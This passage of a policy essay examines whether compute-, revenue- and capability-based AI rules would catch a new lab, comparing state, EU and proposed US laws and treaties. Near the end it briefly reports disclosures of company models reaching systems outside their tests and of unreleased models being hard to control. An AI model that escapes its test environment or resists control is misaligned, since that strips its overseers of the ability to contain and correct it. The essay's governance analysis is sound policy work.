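California's legislators saw part of this problem and wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

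New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations.

The amendments changed which companies count as large. The earlier version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, legislators replaced this with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new test is simpler for companies that operate in both states, but more likely to miss new labs. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $7 billion, could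 have met the old test by spending its investors' money, but it can't meet the new one until it has customers.

New York may be able to adapt its rules faster than California because its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement powers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). But a department usually can't rewrite the definitions in a statute.

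### Agreements among companies and governments

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes an accord with four layers of controls. Companies are supposed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

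The companies have since agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that they must hire external auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for controls and board reviews are due in January. The December timetable lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the sixth company.

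The accord goes further than the laws in one respect, since it covers training and has no compute threshold. If Google developed a new kind of system and considered it a frontier model, its controls under the accord should apply before release. But the accord covers only the companies that signed it, and none of the new labs did.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the same limitation. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign.

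### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

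The bill would also ban systems that merely have a "precursor" trait, any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, according to Del Schlangen's opinion article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally, and the criminal penalties would extend to reckless violations.

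Schlangen objects that the sponsors themselves say today's models can do both, so the bill would outlaw AI that the leading labs already have. Some supporters would probably welcome that. Senator Bernie Sanders's office presents the ban as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their earlier promises to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

The ban on funding is the most unusual part for new labs. Investors often know what a secretive lab is doing before officials do, and the bill would give them a reason to ask about it. The bill would also cause immediate trouble for some business plans, such as those of Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop and Jerry Tworek's Core Automation, which both plan to automate AI research, the first trait on the list.

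### One invented lab under every rule

Suppose a San Francisco lab with an office in New York has 60 staff and $1 billion from investors. It has no revenue and has released nothing. Its largest training run used 3×10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $2 million at the prices used earlier to compare training runs. The lab is working on a system that learns from experience.

| Rule | What triggers it | Duties today | What would bring the lab in |
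|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market | None | Releasing its system there, if the system counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The same, plus more than 10^25 FLOP or designation by the Commission | None | Planning a larger run for the EU market, or designation |
| California's SB 53, basic duties | Starting to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | None | Starting a run about 33 times as large |
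| SB 53, large developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | None | A larger run and a very successful product |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same tests as California, from January 1, 2027 | None | The same steps as in California |
| White House Accord | Signing it | None | Signing it |
| Paris Call | Signing it | None | Signing it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system with one precursor trait | None, because it is only a bill | Congress passing the bill, if the system had such a trait |

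The lab has no duties under any of these rules, though ordinary laws against things like fraud and hacking still apply to it.

Suppose the lab's method works and improves with scale. In March 2027 the lab starts a run that will use 2×10^26 FLOP and cost about $134 million. That day it becomes a frontier developer under California law and has to start reporting critical incidents. If it intends to sell the model in Europe, it also has to notify the Commission within two weeks. In September it releases the model in the United States with a short report that covers things like supported languages and intended uses. California doesn't require the lab to publish the results of any test for dangerous abilities. The lab earns $600 million in 2028, so it must have a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk from January 2029, nearly two years after the run started.

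If the method never needs a larger run, the lab could sell its system in California and New York without taking on any duties under either state's AI law. The EU's basic duties would apply if the system generated language, because 3×10^24 FLOP is well above the 10^23 threshold in the Commission's guidelines. The heavier duties would depend on the Commission noticing the system and designating it.

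If a system learns while in use, it is unclear how much of its computation counts towards the legal thresholds, because both the EU and California include some training that happens after the first run. Suppose a lab's system learned continuously on 1,000 H100 chips at peak speed, adding about 10^18 operations a second. If all of that counted as training, the system would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 116 days and California's threshold of 10^26 after about three years. Nobody has yet tested in court whether it would count.

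The lab could also start from somebody else's language model, as a developer of a hybrid might. SB 53 counts the original training run when deciding whether the model is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so a company that only retrained the model probably wouldn't qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company takes on a developer's duties for the modified model if its retraining used more than a third of the original compute. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3×10^24, slightly more than the invented lab's largest run.

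Finally, the lab could publish a paper explaining how to build its system without releasing a model. The EU and state laws regulate models, so publishing the paper wouldn't trigger any of the duties described here. This is the least covered of the four routes by which a dangerous new system could appear.

### A cheap method at a leading lab

SB 53 has a gap even for the companies it was designed to cover. OpenAI is a large frontier developer, but most of its duties as one concern its frontier models. If OpenAI found a new method and trained a system with 3×10^24 FLOP, the system would be too small to count as a frontier model. OpenAI could use it extensively inside the company and leave it out of the quarterly summary of internal risks.

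The law's whistleblower provisions have a wider scope. They protect a frontier developer's safety staff when they report catastrophic danger from any foundation model, whatever its size. A safety employee at OpenAI could therefore report the small system to California's attorney general. An employee of the invented lab wouldn't have this protection, because the lab isn't a frontier developer. Extending the protection to every company that develops general-purpose AI would cost little and require no paperwork from companies with nothing to hide. But it would help only if an employee recognised the danger and was willing to report it.

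### Lower compute thresholds

Lawmakers could lower the compute thresholds. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the invented lab. Crossing it costs about $670,000, so it would also cover many small companies and some university groups. To cover the brain-like system that Steven Byrnes expects, the threshold would have to be about 10^22 FLOP, which costs less than $7,000 to cross.

The threshold would also have to keep falling. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer in 2029 could match a 10^26-FLOP model from 2026 with 3.7×10^24 FLOP. MIRI forecast a roughly twentyfold fall for the next year, and if that rate continued for three years, the developer would need only about 10^22 FLOP. Legislatures don't usually amend a law every year, and each amendment would apply the law to more people doing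 harmless work.

A low threshold is easier to defend if it requires very little. A developer that crossed 10^24 FLOP might only have to send the government a one-page notice, with testing and security duties starting at a higher threshold. The EU's two tiers already work somewhat like this, though both depend on a model being released. The best objection is that the notices would be nearly useless, because officials can't tell hundreds of training runs apart by size alone, and developers treat the method, which is what matters, as a trade secret.

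### Triggers based on tested capability

Regulators could judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. The EU's power of designation already works partly this way, and the Sanders and Casar bill almost entirely so. A capability test would treat a brain-like system and a language model alike if both could break into the same computer network.

SB 53 lists useful criteria for judging such proposals. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complex that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Definitions based on compute do well on the first two criteria, while those based on capability do badly on both because nobody knows what a new kind of system can do until someone has built it and spent weeks testing it.

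The bigger problem is deciding who has to run the tests. If only systems with a dangerous capability must be tested, nobody has to look for that capability until someone has already found it. Regulators would need another trigger for testing, which would again be compute or spending. A workable version might require a short, standard set of tests from everyone above a low compute threshold, and impose heavy duties only on developers whose systems did alarmingly well. That would be an improvement for systems that develop gradually, but it would help much less with the sudden jump that Byrnes thinks possible, or with a system that keeps learning after its tests.

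### Regulating companies by research spending

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI rather than individual models. The rules might cover a company based on its annual spending on AI research and development, regardless of the size of its latest training run.

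This would close the gap for a cheap system built at a leading lab. OpenAI would be responsible for all its risky work, including unreleased systems and research methods worth stealing. Spending also meets the criteria on California's list well, because a company knows its budget before the year starts and an accountant can check the total afterwards.

A spending threshold is also better than revenue at finding new labs. Revenue reflects how many customers a company has, which is nearly irrelevant to whether it is about to discover something. If the invented lab spent its $1 billion over four years, or $250 million a year, a threshold of $1 billion a year would miss it but one of $200 million would catch it. The lower threshold would also catch AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop if they spent their money within five years. California could get much of the same benefit by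 counting money raised from investors alongside revenue. A $500 million limit would then cover all three companies and Safe Superintelligence, provided that legislators also dropped the compute test for them.

The lower spending threshold would catch many companies whose research isn't dangerous, such as carmakers and banks, so the law would also need to define the relevant research, which would be hard for a paradigm nobody has seen. The best objection is that spending is another measure of scale, so the law would still miss small teams. Ten researchers who needed ten H100s would spend a few million dollars a year, which is below any sensible threshold.

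### Limits on chips or on research

MIRI published a draft treaty in late 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and oversee runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

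The invented lab's largest run would be three times the legal limit. Byrnes's system is a harder case because its cluster would be too small for the treaty's monitors to know about, even though the run would be subject to oversight. Ten H100s running at peak speed for two weeks perform about 1.2×10^22 operations. Inspectors would have to rely on the ban on research, backed by informants and intelligence agencies.

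Barnett found that about half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s. He describes two ways to cap compute. Governments could give each researcher a budget, such as 10^21 operations a month, or limit how many chips anyone may own, using a central registry and hardware that confirms each chip's location. He thinks caps would work only alongside legal restrictions, and he warns that scarce compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it. This is the best objection to limiting chips alone, because a cap meant to delay the next paradigm could lead talented people to the version of it that is hardest to monitor.

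Restricting research directly would avoid that problem but would be extremely hard to enforce. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls regulating people who experiment with toy models and publish their code "a hell of an ask", and thinks it is so unlikely to happen that discussing it is a waste of time. He also expects only a marginal benefit from governments knowing where all the giant data centres are and what they are running. Sanders and Casar compare their bill's prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those weapons are easier to control, partly because uranium and plutonium are hard to make and easy to detect, while ten H100 GPUs fit in an office.

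Compute limits make more sense if the next method needs a lot of compute. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a crude early version would take about 3×10^26 FLOP. The treaty would ban a run that large, and the state laws would cover it if the system counted as a foundation model. So the value of controlling chips and the outsider's chances both depend on how much compute the next method needs.

### Preparing for dangerous systems whoever builds them

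Governments could also make society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

Resilience is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to guess who will find the next paradigm. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer from attacks by language models, brain-like systems and human hackers. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences without knowing what kind of AI helped to design them. Much of this work is worth doing even if the paradigm never changes.

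The objection is that resilience may take too long to build. Replacing old software in hospitals and power grids takes years, and some is never replaced. That might be quick enough if a new system took a decade to spread. But Byrnes allows at most two years for the step to superintelligence, and no one has a plan for making a country resilient to it in that time. Kapoor and his co-authors don't assume that AI research by AI systems will end in superintelligence, so their disagreement with Byrnes is mainly about how powerful the new system would be. Resilience is a good defence against a dangerous tool that many people have, but a much weaker one against a system that can work out new attacks faster than people can respond.

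### The case for concentrating on the leading labs

All these remedies take attention away from companies whose systems are already causing trouble. Mascellino links the accord's language on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached systems outside their tests. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have described unreleased models that are hard to control. No new lab is known to have anything comparable, and an official with ten skilled evaluators would be foolish to send five of them to watch companies that may never produce a working system. California's legislators made a similar choice when they wrote SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

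The leading labs would also probably end up with much of what the outsiders discover, as Google did with the Toronto researchers' work. If Google bought the hypothetical lab, the lab would become an affiliate, and Google's revenue would make the lab a large developer once it started a training run above 10^26 operations. But a minority stake, like the one Google's parent, Alphabet, holds in Discovery Loop, doesn't make a company an affiliate unless it gives the investor control.

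This argument supports sending most of the evaluators to the leading labs, but it is a weaker reason to ignore everyone else. A leading lab can copy a new method only once it knows the method exists. There are still few enough new labs with a billion dollars for one official to know them all. Asking each for a private yearly briefing on its methods and safety tests would take a few weeks of a regulator's time. The labs would have reason to fear leaks, and a lab that didn't understand its own system couldn't give a useful warning. But officials would at least know whom to call, which they might not under the present rules.
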